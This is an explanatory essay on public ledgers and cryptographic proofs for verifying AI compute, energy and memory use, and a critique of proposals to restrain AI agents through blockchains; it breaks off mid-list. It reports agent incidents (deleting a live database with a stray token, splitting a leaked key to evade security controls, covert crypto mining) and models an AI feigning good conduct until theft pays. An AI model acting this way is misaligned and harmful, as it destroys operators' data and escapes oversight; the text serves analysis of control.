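# Trustless Systems and Public Ledgers for Verifying AI Resource Use and Constraining Autonomous Agents

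## What a public ledger is and what "trustless" means

A public ledger is a record that anyone can read and check. It is append-only, meaning that people can add entries but cannot remove or rewrite old ones without leaving evidence. The best-known kind is the blockchain, which many computers keep together, using a fixed procedure to agree on each new entry. Blockchains became widely known through Bitcoin, a digital currency that went online in 2009, and payments are still their main use. Researchers have since looked at using them for other records whose keeper may have a reason to cheat, including records of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems consume and spend.

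Four resources are at issue. Compute is the computing power an AI uses, which engineers count in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). Energy is the electricity used by the chips and their cooling. Memory holds the model and its data while the chips work. Money is what an operator spends, either directly or through an AI agent, which is an AI system that takes actions over many steps with little human direction.

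In each of these cases, one party makes a claim about its own conduct and another wants to check it. Cryptographers call the first party the prover and the second the verifier. If a data centre declares which jobs it ran last month, it is the prover, and a regulator, customer or foreign government that doubts the declaration is the verifier. The verifier could ask to inspect everything, but the prover may have trade secrets to protect. An auditor could inspect on the verifier's behalf, but then both sides have to trust the auditor. Cryptography reduces how much the verifier must accept without checking, and most of its methods start from the hash.

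### Hashes, signatures and commitments

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, the function Bitcoin uses, always produces a 32-byte hash. The same input always produces the same hash, and a tiny change to the input produces a completely different one. For example, the hash of the character "1" begins 6b86b273, while the hash of "2" begins d4735e3a.

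*Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists three properties that make a hash function secure. It must be infeasible to find an input that produces a given hash (preimage resistance), a second input with the same hash as a given input (second-preimage resistance), or any two inputs that share a hash (collision resistance). Collisions must exist, because inputs are unlimited and SHA-256 has only 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, but finding one takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts. The whole Bitcoin network, at its 2015 speed of 300 quadrillion hashes a second, would need about 3.6 × 10¹³ years to make that many attempts, over two thousand times the age of the universe.

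A digital signature shows which private key was used to sign a message. The signer keeps this key secret, but anyone may have the mathematically related public key. A signing algorithm combines the private key with the message to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can run a second algorithm to check it. *A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies* (Garfinkel, 2021) explains that the checking algorithm accepts only a signature made from that exact message with that private key. The mathematics doesn't connect the key to a person or company, so a thief who copies a data centre's private key can sign as the data centre.

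A commitment is a short published value, usually a hash, that fixes data without revealing it. The publisher later "opens" the commitment by releasing the data, which anyone can then hash and compare with the published value. WikiLeaks has posted hashes of documents before releasing them, and Garfinkel reports at least one case in which the released files did not match. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that publishes a hash of its model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. The company can then prove that an answer came from those weights while keeping them secret.

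A plain hash hides data only if nobody can guess the data. If a record contains only a date and a number of chips, a reader can hash every plausible combination until one matches. The usual remedy is to add a long random string to the data before hashing it.

### The hash chain

Haber and Stornetta, two researchers at the telecommunications laboratory Bellcore, used hashes to date documents in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991). A time-stamping service can sign a statement that it received a certain hash on a certain day, but a dishonest service can sign a false date. Their scheme therefore makes each certificate depend on the one before it. Certificate number n contains the time, the client's identity, the hash of the client's document and data from certificate n − 1. The service cannot postdate a document, because the certificate would need data from requests that have not yet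 arrived. It cannot backdate one either, because other clients already hold the certificates from the earlier period. The only remaining way to cheat is to fabricate a chain of false certificates longer than even the most suspicious challenger would check.

Stripped of detail, a hash chain follows the rule

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ xₙ)

where xₙ is the new entry, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. A change to entry 5 changes h₅, which changes h₆, and so on up to the present. A reader who has kept only the latest hash can therefore detect a change anywhere in the history. The company Surety has run such a chain since 1995 and has printed its current hash in the *New York Times*, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020). To rewrite its history unnoticed, Surety would have to recall the newspapers.

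### A Merkle tree with a million records

Proving that a chain contains a particular entry is inefficient, since the verifier needs the hashes that link that entry to the latest one. The Merkle tree, which Ralph Merkle proposed in the late 1970s, makes the proof much shorter. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) added Merkle trees to the time-stamping scheme so that one published value could cover many documents.

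Suppose a data centre ran 1,048,576 jobs last month and has a record of each, giving the customer, the chips, the start time and the chip-hours. (The number is 2²⁰, which keeps the arithmetic clean.) The centre builds its tree from the bottom:

1. It hashes every record, which gives 1,048,576 "leaf" hashes.
2. It joins neighbouring leaf hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives 524,288 new hashes.
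3. It pairs and hashes those in turn, halving the number each time. After 20 rounds of pairing a single hash remains, the root.

The centre publishes the root, a 32-byte hash that commits the centre to every record and to their order. In practice, the builder also puts a 0 byte in front of each record and a 1 byte in front of each pair of hashes before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a record. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) sets out this rule for a public log of website certificates.

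Some weeks later, a regulator asks about job 700,000. The centre sends the record, its position in the list and 20 "sibling" hashes, one from each level of the tree below the root. Each sibling is the hash that the centre had paired with the one on the path from this record to the root. At 32 bytes each, the hashes total 640 bytes. The regulator hashes the record, joins the result to the first sibling and hashes again, then repeats this with each remaining sibling up to the root. The record's position determines whether each sibling goes on the left or the right. If the final value equals the published root, the record was in the committed list.

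The check takes 21 hash computations. Without the tree, the regulator would have needed all the leaf hashes, about 34 million bytes. Doubling the number of jobs would add one hash to the proof. The proof exposes the leaf hash of one neighbouring record, but the other customers' records stay private provided each contains a random string.

Suppose that, after publication, someone at the centre changes the figure for job 700,000 from 4,000 chip-hours to 400. This changes the leaf hash and all 20 hashes above it, including the root. When the regulator combines the altered record with the same 640 bytes, the result does not match the published root. To hide the change, the centre would need a different set of siblings leading from the false record to the old root, and finding one would mean finding a collision in the hash function. Publishing a new root would not hide the change either, as long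 as somebody has kept the old one.

The centre can still delete the record or refuse to produce it, and the regulator then knows only that a proof is missing. A mismatch does not restore the original figure either. Somebody also has to do the checking, but a regulator with the full archive can recompute all of the roughly two million hashes in seconds on an ordinary computer.

The design that Garfinkel calls a hash-linked log combines chains and trees. The keeper groups records into blocks, and each block has a short header with the date, the Merkle root of the block's records and the hash of the previous header. If the centre published one header a month, a changed January record would no longer match the Merkle root in January's header. Replacing that root would change the header's hash, which would then no longer match the hash stored in February's header.

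### Consensus

When a log has a single keeper, hashing alone does not stop that keeper from maintaining two histories, each internally consistent, and showing one to the regulator and the other to customers. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own design. Readers can detect the deception by comparing the hashes they hold, and some public logs rely on this comparison instead of a blockchain. In a blockchain, many computers, called nodes, each hold a copy of the log and agree on every addition through a shared procedure called the consensus protocol.

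The problem is most acute for digital money. A digital coin is only data, so its owner can sign it over to two people at once. Banks prevent this by checking each payment against their own books. In 2008, the pseudonymous Nakamoto's *Bitcoin* proposed a way to prevent it without a bank. A payee needs to know that a coin has not already been spent, and can be sure of that only by knowing about all payments. Participants therefore have to announce payments publicly and agree on a single order. Nakamoto took the chain of hashes from Haber and Stornetta, whom the paper cites, and added a way for strangers to agree on it.

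Earlier consensus protocols ran on a fixed set of known computers and worked as long as about two-thirds of them followed the rules. In a network that anyone can join, giving each computer one vote doesn't work, because one person can set up thousands of false identities (a Sybil attack). Bitcoin instead ties influence to computing power, which is scarce.

Under proof of work, the scarce resource is computing power. Nodes called miners add an arbitrary number to a block of new transactions and hash the result, trying new numbers until the hash starts with enough zeros. There is no known shortcut. In a demonstration by Yaga and colleagues, an old computer took 10,730,896 guesses and 54 seconds to get six leading zeros, and 934,224,175 guesses and an hour and 18 minutes to get seven. Other nodes can check an answer with a single hash, so it serves as evidence that someone spent the computing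 power. The first miner to succeed adds the block and collects a reward in new coins and fees. The other nodes accept the valid chain with the most work behind it.

Anyone who wants to change an old block has to redo the work for it and every later block while honest miners keep extending the chain. If honest miners have a share p of the computing power and the attacker has a smaller share q, the attacker's chance of catching up from z blocks behind is (q/p)ᶻ, which shrinks quickly as z grows. Nakamoto calculated how many further blocks a payee should wait for to push the risk of a reversal below 0.1%, allowing for work the attacker may have done in secret. The payee should wait for five blocks if the attacker has 10% of the power and 24 if the attacker has 30%. An attacker with half the power or more always catches up eventually.

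Proof of stake replaces computing power with money. Nodes lock up deposits of the blockchain's own currency, and in the simplest version the protocol picks the next block's publisher at random, in proportion to deposits. A node with 42% of the deposits publishes about 42% of the blocks. Many such systems also confiscate part of a node's deposit if it breaks the rules, a penalty called slashing. Ethereum, the best-known blockchain after Bitcoin, moved from proof of work to proof of stake in 2022, which removed the electricity cost of mining.

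In a permissioned blockchain, an owner or consortium chooses the nodes rather than letting anyone join, so no resource-intensive contest is needed. However, Yaga and colleagues point out that the owner or consortium can replace any number of blocks.

### Smart contracts

The term "smart contract" is older than blockchains. Szabo (1994), in *Smart Contracts*, defined it as "a computerized transaction protocol that executes the terms of a contract" and hoped it would reduce the need for trusted intermediaries. Today the term usually means a program stored on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them only by its coded rules. When a user sends the program a signed message, the blockchain's nodes run the program on that message. They must all agree on the result, which they record.

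The program cannot look anything up, because the nodes must agree on its result and two nodes that fetched the same web page a second apart might get different answers. Outside facts have to be supplied as inputs, usually through a service called an oracle. Repeating every computation on many machines also takes a lot of computing power, so blockchains such as Ethereum charge a fee, called "gas", for the computation a contract uses.

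The data centre could place a deposit in a smart contract that returns the money only if the centre answers each request for a record within a week, with a valid proof against its Merkle root. The contract can easily check the proof's 21 hashes, so no bank or court has to decide whether the proof is good. But running a large AI model inside the contract would be far too expensive, and the contract cannot verify that job 700,000 really took 4,000 chip-hours.

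### Trust moved, not removed

Blockchains are not literally trustless, though enthusiasts began calling them that after Nakamoto wrote of "cryptographic proof instead of trust". Yaga and colleagues list the idea among the common misconceptions about the technology. In Machine Design's *NIST Report Explains Blockchain*, Yaga says "You do need trust", just not in a third party like a bank.

The word "trustless" is still useful if it is defined exactly. A system is trustless if its users need not trust any single party, though they still rely on stated assumptions about mathematics, software, hardware and other participants. A sceptic can examine these assumptions one at a time, and four of them matter most.

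The most basic assumption is that the cryptography remains unbroken. If somebody found a practical way to produce SHA-256 collisions, the data centre could prepare two versions of a record with the same hash and later reveal whichever suited it. Signatures are more vulnerable than hash functions, because a large quantum computer would break the common signature schemes, whereas hash functions would only need longer outputs.

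A blockchain keeps a single history as long as honest participants control a majority of its computing power or deposits. Nobody can prove in advance that they will, so the assumption depends on a majority being expensive to acquire and on large holders wanting the currency to keep its value.

Nodes run a contract's code as written, including its mistakes. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in an Ethereum contract called the DAO and took about $50 million. Most of the community then adopted a new version of the blockchain that returned the money, which showed that enough people acting together can overrule a ledger.

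Evidence that originates in a chip depends on sound hardware. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that runs code the machine's owner cannot inspect or alter. It can issue an attestation, which is a signed statement of which code is running. Allen and colleagues warn that nothing in the design would stop a manufacturer and a spy agency from colluding to issue valid attestations for a fake environment.

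Few tools need all four. The Merkle proof needs a secure hash function, correct checking software running on a sound computer, and a verifier who holds the right root. It needs an honest majority only if the verifier got the root from a blockchain.

"Trustless" differs in meaning from "trustworthy" and "transparent". A system is trustworthy if relying on it is justified. A well-run bank's books can be trustworthy even though customers have to trust the bank, while a smart contract with a serious bug is trustless in design but not trustworthy. A system is transparent if outsiders can see into it. A company that posts its electricity use on its website is being transparent, but readers still have to trust it because it can change the figures at any time. Claims can also be checked without making the underlying information public. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true, such as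 that a program gave a certain output, and reveals nothing else.

Allen and colleagues call a system "decentralised" if no single entity or small cluster can exert meaningful control over it. They add that many projects in the field are decentralised in name only. Decentralisation is often how a system becomes trustless, but it is not the only way. For example, one company can produce a zero-knowledge proof on its own computers, and the verifier can check it without a network of nodes.

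### What a ledger gives its readers and what it does not

A sound public ledger gives its readers integrity (they can detect later changes), order and a single version of the record. Yaga and colleagues prefer "tamper evident and tamper resistant" to the usual "immutable", because a longer competing chain can still replace a blockchain's newest blocks, and a blockchain that most of its nodes have abandoned is easy to rewrite.

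Order means that each entry can be shown to have come after the entries it builds on and before those that build on it. This gives only limited information about clock time. Haber and Stornetta cautioned that a time-stamp is in general only evidence that nobody has back-dated a document. A data centre could write up a job three weeks after running it, and the ledger would show only when the record arrived.

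A public ledger has a single version, so all readers see the same settled entries. Allen and colleagues compare a blockchain to a public bulletin board. A regulator and a customer read the same entry, and the data centre cannot show each of them a different one.

A ledger does not establish that an entry was true when somebody made it, a limitation known as the oracle problem. If an electricity meter is faulty, or the operator has run a cable around it, the ledger will preserve the wrong reading. A signature from the meter can usefully show where the reading came from, but it does not show that the reading is correct.

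A ledger also does not establish completeness, meaning that no records are missing. The data centre in the example could run 1,048,577 jobs, leave out the one it wants to hide, publish the root of the rest and answer every later query honestly, and all its proofs would pass. Bitcoin avoids this problem because a bitcoin exists only as entries in the ledger, so a payment that never reaches the ledger has not moved any coins. This does not carry over to computing, because a chip can run a job without anyone recording it.

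Outside pressure can sometimes make up for this. Laurie and colleagues expect web browsers to reject certificates that are not in a log, which gives website owners a strong reason to log theirs. An ordinary AI chip has no comparable rule and runs jobs whether or not they are recorded.

Of the four resources, only money can exist inside a ledger, and only as a digital currency on that ledger. A smart contract can control all the coins it holds, but not its owner's bank account. Compute, energy and memory are physical, so a ledger can only record someone's report of them, and a verifier also needs evidence linking that report to the machines.

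## The argument that a ledger could restrain an AI

Since 2014, several writers have proposed using blockchains and smart contracts to restrain AI systems. If an AI had to pay, sign agreements and prove its identity on a ledger, the ledger's rules would limit what it could do, and nobody would have to trust a company or government to apply them.

The AI researcher Omohundro sketched an early version of this argument in *Cryptocurrencies, Smart Contracts, and Artificial Intelligence* (2014). Omohundro pointed out that self-driving cars would need to follow the rules of the road, automated businesses to follow securities law, and automated markets to collect the right taxes. Smart contracts seemed "a natural way to impose legal and safety constraints" on such systems. Omohundro offers no design and says at the end that the field still needs many new ideas.

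In an interview with the technology publisher O'Reilly, Omohundro explained why even a harmless-looking AI might need restraining. A program whose only goal is to play chess would play better with more computing power, so unless it has a reason not to, it will try to break into other computers and run itself there.

Another version of the proposal, from about the same time, relies on reputation. To pursue almost any goal, an AI has to prove who it is, gain access to computers and data, and make payments. Suppose each step required the network's signed approval, and the network approved only agents in good standing. An agent that behaved badly would lose the means to pursue its goals. On this view, it doesn't matter if a malicious agent pretends to be benevolent, because it has to behave well to keep its access.

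*Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (Carlson, 2019) expanded the idea into eleven "axioms" for controlling AI that exceeds human abilities. They include licences for dangerous technology, an identity code for every critical component, a permanent record of which components an AI has used, and a code of ethics stored on a ledger so that nobody can alter it. The last axiom is ostracism. An AI seeking domination needs more and more of society's resources, so people can restrain it by refusing to supply them.

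Carlson suggests a special token for buying server time. The token's program would check that the buyer complies with safety agreements before allowing a purchase, and it could flag a buyer whose requests were growing exponentially. Carlson models such checks on cell division, in which a cell can't enter the next stage until it passes certain tests. The paper calls the axioms "necessary and sufficient" but gives no formal proof.

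In the broadest version of the argument, the world does all its business through blockchains. Every transaction carries a fee, so a hostile AI that attempted a long series of harmful actions would run out of money, or at least slow down enough for people to switch to a copy of the ledger that excludes it. Many participants share control of the ledger, so none could dominate the rest. The limits also come from mathematics, which constrains a superintelligence as much as anyone else.

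Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, argued more modestly in *Why Cryptoeconomics and X-Risk Researchers Should Listen to Each Other More* (2016) that blockchain designers and AI safety researchers face the same basic problem of regulating a complex and clever system with a simple one that is hard to change. In a blockchain, the clever system consists of people looking for ways to profit from the rules. The designers' successes and failures could therefore teach AI researchers something, even if no AI ever ran on a blockchain.

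### The five premises

The strong version of the proposal depends on five premises:

1. An AI needs outside resources, such as computing power and money, to do serious harm.
2. It can get those resources only through the ledger.
3. No intelligence can break the ledger's rules, because they rest on mathematics.
4. People can write the right limits as code that acts on reliable inputs.
5. Other participants will refuse to deal with an agent that breaks the limits.

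If all five premises hold, a dangerous AI can get what it needs only on terms that people have set. The third premise overstates what mathematics guarantees, since a blockchain also depends on an honest majority and on cryptography that nobody has yet broken. The fourth runs into the oracle problem. The other three concern the world around the ledger and would need defending even if the ledger were perfect.

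### Harm without new resources

Some kinds of harm would take an AI far more than the computer it runs on. It would need a great deal of computing power or money to train a stronger successor, run thousands of copies of itself or hire people, and withholding those resources could stop it.

But an agent can also do harm with the access it already has. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case from April 2026 at PocketOS, a small maker of software for car rental businesses. A coding agent working in a test environment ran into a problem with its login credentials. In a file that had nothing to do with its task, it came across a token that gave access to the company's cloud provider. With that token, it deleted the storage volume holding the live database. The agent bought nothing, so a spending limit would not have stopped it.

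*Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026) reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded 30 incidents involving autonomous agents since 2022. They include unauthorised deletions, cyber intrusions, financial transactions and interference with shutdown controls. A rule about payments applies directly to only one of these types, the financial transactions.

An AI can also do harm by persuading people, which requires only someone to talk to. In *How Blockchains Increase Artificial Responsibility*, law professor Kolber (2018) argues that intelligence alone is not the danger and that a superintelligence with no control over the world need not worry us much. This supports the first premise, but Kolber makes an exception for a machine that can coax or manipulate people into doing what it wants.

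Transaction fees are also a poor defence, because they rise with the number of transactions or the amount of computation, not with the harm done. Suppose each action on the ledger cost a dollar. A firm that made a million routine purchases would pay $1 million, while an agent that needed 500 purchases to prepare an attack would pay $500. A fee high enough to deter the agent would ruin the firm, which would have to pay it a million times.

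The first premise is therefore true of harms that require scale but false of many others, so the whole argument is defensible only if its conclusion is limited to harms that require scale.

### Resources outside the ledger

The second premise is false today. Cloud companies rent out servers for ordinary money, and the servers will run any program. An AI that started as a program on a blockchain would have good reason to move to a rented server, because it would run several orders of magnitude faster without thousands of nodes repeating each step. The blockchain would restrain the AI only until it gained access to a server.

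An AI might get an access key without paying for it. Mawson reports that an OpenAI agent published a secret access key on the code-sharing site GitHub while trying to obtain another team's work, and split the key into pieces to evade security controls. Such keys generally work for whoever holds them, and no ledger records when they change hands.

An AI can also use a ledger to get funds. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025), a position paper from Cornell Tech and the blockchain research group IC3, mentions an agent under development at the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba's researchers found that the agent had opened covert network tunnels to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. Mining turns computing power into money without a bank or an employer.

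A defender can reply that the premise describes a possible future, not the present. If everything of value were on the ledger, an AI that copied itself to an ordinary server would have little to act on there and could do little harm, however intelligent it was.

This is a fair point about a computer with no network connection, but a computer can be off the ledger and still be connected. Almost all ordinary computers are on the internet, and the ledger itself depends on an ordinary network, because its nodes have to exchange messages before they can agree on an entry. An AI on that network could send messages, probe other machines for weaknesses, or persuade someone with access to the ledger to act on its behalf.

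A ledger that controls a sale does not thereby control what the buyer does next. Suppose an agent in good standing rents a server through a smart contract, claiming it will forecast the weather, and uses it to attack a hospital's network. The ledger shows a valid lease and an on-time payment. To prevent such misuse, every server, laboratory machine and robot would have to check with the ledger before carrying out an instruction, and nobody could be free to build one that didn't. The restraint would then come from the hardware and from whoever can compel its makers, and the ledger would only pass on the decision. Developers who accepted such checks might also fall behind competitors whose AI ran faster without them.

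Moving more of the economy onto blockchains could even make machines harder to control. Kolber uses the term "artificial responsibility" for machines' ability to control important matters when people have little opportunity to veto their decisions or take back control. The DAO was an Ethereum contract that had raised $160 million from strangers before an attacker drained it in 2016. It had no managers or board, so no authority could simply return the money. Some purists opposed any rescue, arguing that the attacker had only done what the code allowed. While the rescue was still a proposal, Buterin noted that it was possible only because the DAO's rules imposed a long delay on every action.

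This danger is also limited. Allen and colleagues point out that although a cryptocurrency wallet lets an agent trade without human approval, its operator can still shut down the model or the servers. This ordinary form of control does not require a ledger, but it does not recover money that a contract has already paid out.

### Refusing to deal with a bad agent

The fifth premise has a long human history. Omohundro's slides for an October 2014 talk list gossip, reputation, punishment and banishment among the ways early human groups of about 150 people kept their members cooperative. People in a group that small recognize one another and soon hear about a theft.

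A ledger identifies an agent by its cryptographic key, and anyone can make a new key in a moment. An agent that has ruined its reputation can return with a new key, as in the Sybil attack on voting. The network could give newcomers almost no access, but that would also penalise honest ones.

A better remedy is to tie each agent to a person or company that can't easily change its name. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that supports open-source software, announced plans for an Agent Name Service. It would let people check whom an agent represents, what permissions it has, and whether its code and history are unchanged. The service builds on the Domain Name System, the internet's existing directory of site names, so a stable identity doesn't require a blockchain. A banned agent could still hire a reputable one to make purchases for it.

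Even when everyone knows an agent has broken the rules, some people and companies will still do business with it. Plenty of people buy from companies whose owners they dislike, because the goods are cheap and one customer makes no difference. A company that sells server time to a dangerous AI likewise keeps the whole payment and bears only a small part of the risk.

The ban also fails if a single supplier breaks it. Suppose 1,000 companies rent out servers, and each independently has a 99% chance of refusing a banned agent. The chance that all of them refuse is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Even if each were 99.99% reliable, there would be nearly a 10% chance that at least one would sell to it. Real companies don't decide independently, and a law or a shared blacklist could make them act together, but then much of the restraint would come from the law or the blacklist.

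Carlson proposes making refusal automatic. Smart contracts could turn away banned agents, much as web browsers already warn users away from sites without a security certificate. This would help with sellers who are careless or tempted, but it would not bind those who never adopt the contracts.

Carlson also concedes that an AI might gain unlimited control over resources through voluntary trade, by convincing enough people that they would benefit. The axioms define moral conduct as voluntary exchange without force or fraud, so such a takeover would not violate them. Carlson admits that this definition does not address an extraordinarily persuasive AI.

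A single AI that overpowered all the others would be even harder to ostracise, because it could take what people refused to sell. Carlson proposes to prevent one from emerging by requiring many AIs, perhaps 500, to agree before any of them could unlock the technology for the next generation. The plan works only if the 500 are roughly equal in power, do not collude, and have no rival outside the scheme.

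### Good conduct and good aims

If the ban does work, an agent loses all its access the first time it misbehaves. This gives it a reason to behave, whether its aims are good or bad, and a simple model shows how long that reason lasts.

Let g be what an agent with bad aims gains each month from its access, and let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to each month relative to the month before. If it behaves for ever, its access is worth

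g + dg + d²g + … = g / (1 − d)

Suppose an agent gains g in each period that it keeps its access, and values each period's gain at d times the one before. If it misbehaves, it gains G once and gets nothing afterwards, so it behaves as long as G is smaller than g / (1 − d), the value of its access. With g = 1 and d = 0.99, the access is worth 100, so the agent will pass up a gain of 90 and take a gain of 110. With d = 0.9, perhaps because the agent expects its operator to replace it soon, the access is worth only 10.

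Until a big enough opportunity arises, this agent acts exactly like one with good aims. Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that an agent's aims are bad in this patient way. A year of good conduct is equally expected in either case, so the estimate stays at 10%, though the year is evidence against the agent being reckless or clumsy. To learn more about its aims, the observer would have to see it turn down a gain larger than everything it stood to lose, and few people would want to run that test with real assets.

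A reputation system may also create opportunities for the theft it is meant to deter. As an agent's record grows, people trust it with more money and wider access, which raises G. An agent that could have stolen 5 in its first month might be able to steal 500 after five years of good behavior.

The claim that pretence doesn't matter is therefore true only while G stays below the threshold. Carlson recognises a similar problem in safety testing, where an AI might fake obedience until its release, and hopes to solve it by building the AI around a visible hierarchy of values. A ledger could show that nobody had altered the published values, but not that the AI acts on them. Today's models also don't store their aims in a readable list.

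### A budget and a record

Two weaker claims hold despite these objections. The first is that a ledger could enforce a budget. If a smart contract holds an agent's coins and pays out no more than $50 a day, the agent can't spend them any faster, whatever its aims. This limits what it could gain by misusing them, without anyone having to judge its character. The budget depends on correct code and a secure blockchain, but it doesn't require the whole economy to move onto the ledger. The limit doesn't cover money that the agent earns, borrows or steals elsewhere.

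The other argument is that a ledger could help people verify what an AI has used or done. Outsiders could check a data centre's declared computing jobs, or an agent's purchases, against a record that the operator can't quietly rewrite. Such a record gives regulators, customers and insurers better grounds for acting if something reliable connects it to the machines, but it does not itself stop an AI from doing anything.

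The idea returned to the news in 2026, mostly in this second form, after a series of incidents with misbehaving agents. Roberts (2026), in *The AI industry 'hates crypto people'*, reports on the Advanced AI Society, a group led by Tricia Wang that promotes "proof of control". Wang argues that people can't approve each action once agents carry out trillions of transactions, so machines will have to monitor other machines. The public now has to trust either the AI companies or an outside evaluator such as METR. The group wants agents to prove they are authorized to act, using tools such as distributed ledgers and zero-knowledge proofs, and wants to prevent them from falsifying their logs.

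Roberts acknowledges that the proposal may look self-serving, because the group includes well-known figures from the cryptocurrency industry. Its advisers also include the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and the technology writer Clay Shirky.

The group scheduled version 0.1 of its standard to launch on 23 September 2026, with the Linux Foundation as host. Linux Foundation Decentralized Trust's announcement, *Who's Watching the Machines?* (2026), promises "tamper-evident evidence that an agent stayed within its given controls", linked to a known operator. The evidence is meant to cover provenance, privacy, portability, authorisation, identity and security.

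Evidence that an agent kept to its controls is useful only if the controls were right, and it prevents harm only if a service requires it before carrying out a request. In the PocketOS case, the cloud provider could have rejected the agent's request to delete the volume if it had required proof of the agent's authority. If the provider still accepted the token alone, the evidence would have given PocketOS a better record of the deletion but would not have prevented it.

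## Tying a record to a physical resource

Some ledger entries about a physical resource are themselves evidence that somebody used it, as a Bitcoin block is evidence of computing. Most only record a measurement that a device or person made elsewhere, such as an electricity meter reading.

### Proof of work as a measure of spending

Proof of work is older than blockchains. In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed it as a defence against junk email. A sender would have to solve a small puzzle for each message, a negligible amount of work for one email that adds up over a million. IEEE's *Proof Of Work* traces the idea to Adam Back's Hashcash (1997), which also used it to limit email, and then to Bitcoin.

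The usual puzzle is to find an input whose hash starts with k zero bits. Each bit of a hash is as likely to be 0 as 1, so each try succeeds with probability 1/2ᵏ, and a solution takes 2ᵏ tries on average.

The actual number of tries depends on luck. In the NIST demonstration, each zero was a hexadecimal digit worth four bits, so finding seven zeros would take about 268 million tries on average, but the old computer needed more than three times as many. A prover has about a 1% chance of finishing in a hundredth of the expected tries, and a 37% chance of needing more than expected. A verifier can get a steadier measure by setting many small puzzles. On average, 1,024 puzzles of 30 bits take the same work as one puzzle of 40 bits, but their total usually falls within about 3% of the average.

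Suppose a prover presents a solution with k = 40, which takes 2⁴⁰ or about 1.1 trillion tries on average. The energy used to find it depends on the hardware. A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that also trains AI models, might make 20 billion tries a second and draw 400 watts. It would finish in about 55 seconds and use about 22,000 joules. A Bitcoin mining machine, whose chips can only hash, might use 20 joules per trillion tries, so it would solve the same puzzle with about 22 joules.

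The solution looks the same in both cases, so the verifier can infer energy only by assuming something about the device. The safe assumption is that the prover used the most efficient machine available:

energy spent ≥ (number of tries) × (energy per try on the best machine)

This lower bound falls whenever somebody builds a better machine. It is also an average, because a lucky prover may have spent less.

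The verifier also has to put a fresh random number into the puzzle, or the prover could present an old solution. Even then, the prover may have bought the solution from somebody else, so it shows that someone used the computing power, but not who. The solution also provides little evidence about AI use, because hashing does not train a model. To show that a chip did useful work, the prover needs evidence about the computation itself.

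### Filling a memory

A proof of space is the equivalent for storage. The verifier sends a random seed, from which the prover computes a large table of numbers. The prover stores the table, publishes the table's Merkle root and shows the verifier a sample of entries to prove it computed them correctly. After that, the verifier occasionally asks for the entries at random positions, which the prover must return within a short deadline. Each entry depends on many others, so a prover that has deleted some entries can't recompute them in time.

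If the prover has deleted a tenth of the table and the verifier asks for 100 random entries, the chance that the request includes none of the missing ones is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Each test covers only one moment, so the verifier has to repeat it. Filecoin, a network that pays people to store files, requires its providers to prove repeatedly that they still hold their own encoded copies.

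A proof of secure erasure fills a device's memory in order to show that nothing else is in it. Suppose a verifier wants to know that a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory no longer holds a certain model:

1. The verifier sends the chip 80 gigabytes of random data. Nobody can compress random data, so the chip needs its whole memory to hold it and must overwrite whatever was there. Over a 10-gigabit connection, this takes 64 seconds.
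2. When all the data has arrived, the verifier sends a random key.
3. The chip hashes the key followed by the data and returns the hash within half a second.
4. The verifier computes the same hash from its own copy and compares the two.

The key comes last because a chip that had it earlier could hash the data as it arrived and store none of it. The deadline limits how much of the data the chip could have moved to a disk to make room for the model. If the disk supplies 10 gigabytes a second, the chip could fetch at most 5 gigabytes in time, so a large model could not have stayed in memory, though a small one might have. The proof also can't cover the small amount of memory that the hashing program needs.

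The test covers only that chip's memory at that moment. An operator who copied the model to another drive beforehand can remove it from the chip, pass the test, and load it again afterwards.

### Floors and ceilings

These proofs can establish the minimum resources a prover has used or holds, but not the maximum. If a company owns two identical chips and declares only one, the declared chip can answer every challenge correctly while the other trains a model in a different building. The verifier receives the same messages as it would if the second chip did not exist, so it can't detect that chip from the messages, and better cryptography wouldn't help because the proofs are already correct.

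A customer who pays for 1,000 chips needs a floor, to know that there are at least 1,000, and the seller has no reason to hide any. A regulator who limits the size of training runs needs a ceiling, and the company has a reason to show only some of its chips.

A lower bound on declared use gives an upper bound on all other use if the verifier knows the total capacity. If a prover has capacity C and proves that it used P of it for declared purposes, at most C − P was left for anything else. Secure erasure depends on this subtraction, with C taken from the chip's design, and so does compute accounting. A site with 1,000 chips can deliver 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month, so if proofs cover 700,000 of them, at most 20,000 are unexplained. But if the site actually has 1,100 chips, 92,000 chip-hours are unexplained, and the proofs would not reveal the difference.

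The other way to get an upper limit is to control the supply, as a smart contract does with the coins it holds. If a data centre has a 10-megawatt grid connection and no other source of power, such as a generator, the cable and circuit breaker prevent it from using more than 240 megawatt-hours a day, whatever its operator declares.

### A power meter that signs its readings

A power meter can make a report of energy use hard to alter, although the report alone doesn't prove the use. Suppose a meter on the data centre's supply cable measures voltage and current and keeps a running total of the energy. Every 15 minutes it signs a message containing its identity number, the time, the total and a message serial number, and the operator posts the message to a public ledger. The signature protects each message from alteration, and a gap in the serial numbers shows that the operator has withheld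 a message.

To accept the total as the site's energy use, a reader still has to trust four things:

1. The sensor is accurate, and nobody has tampered with it or set it to read low.
2. The signing key exists only inside the meter. Anyone with a copy could sign invented readings on an ordinary computer.
3. The meter is on the right cable. An operator could move it to one that supplies only the offices.
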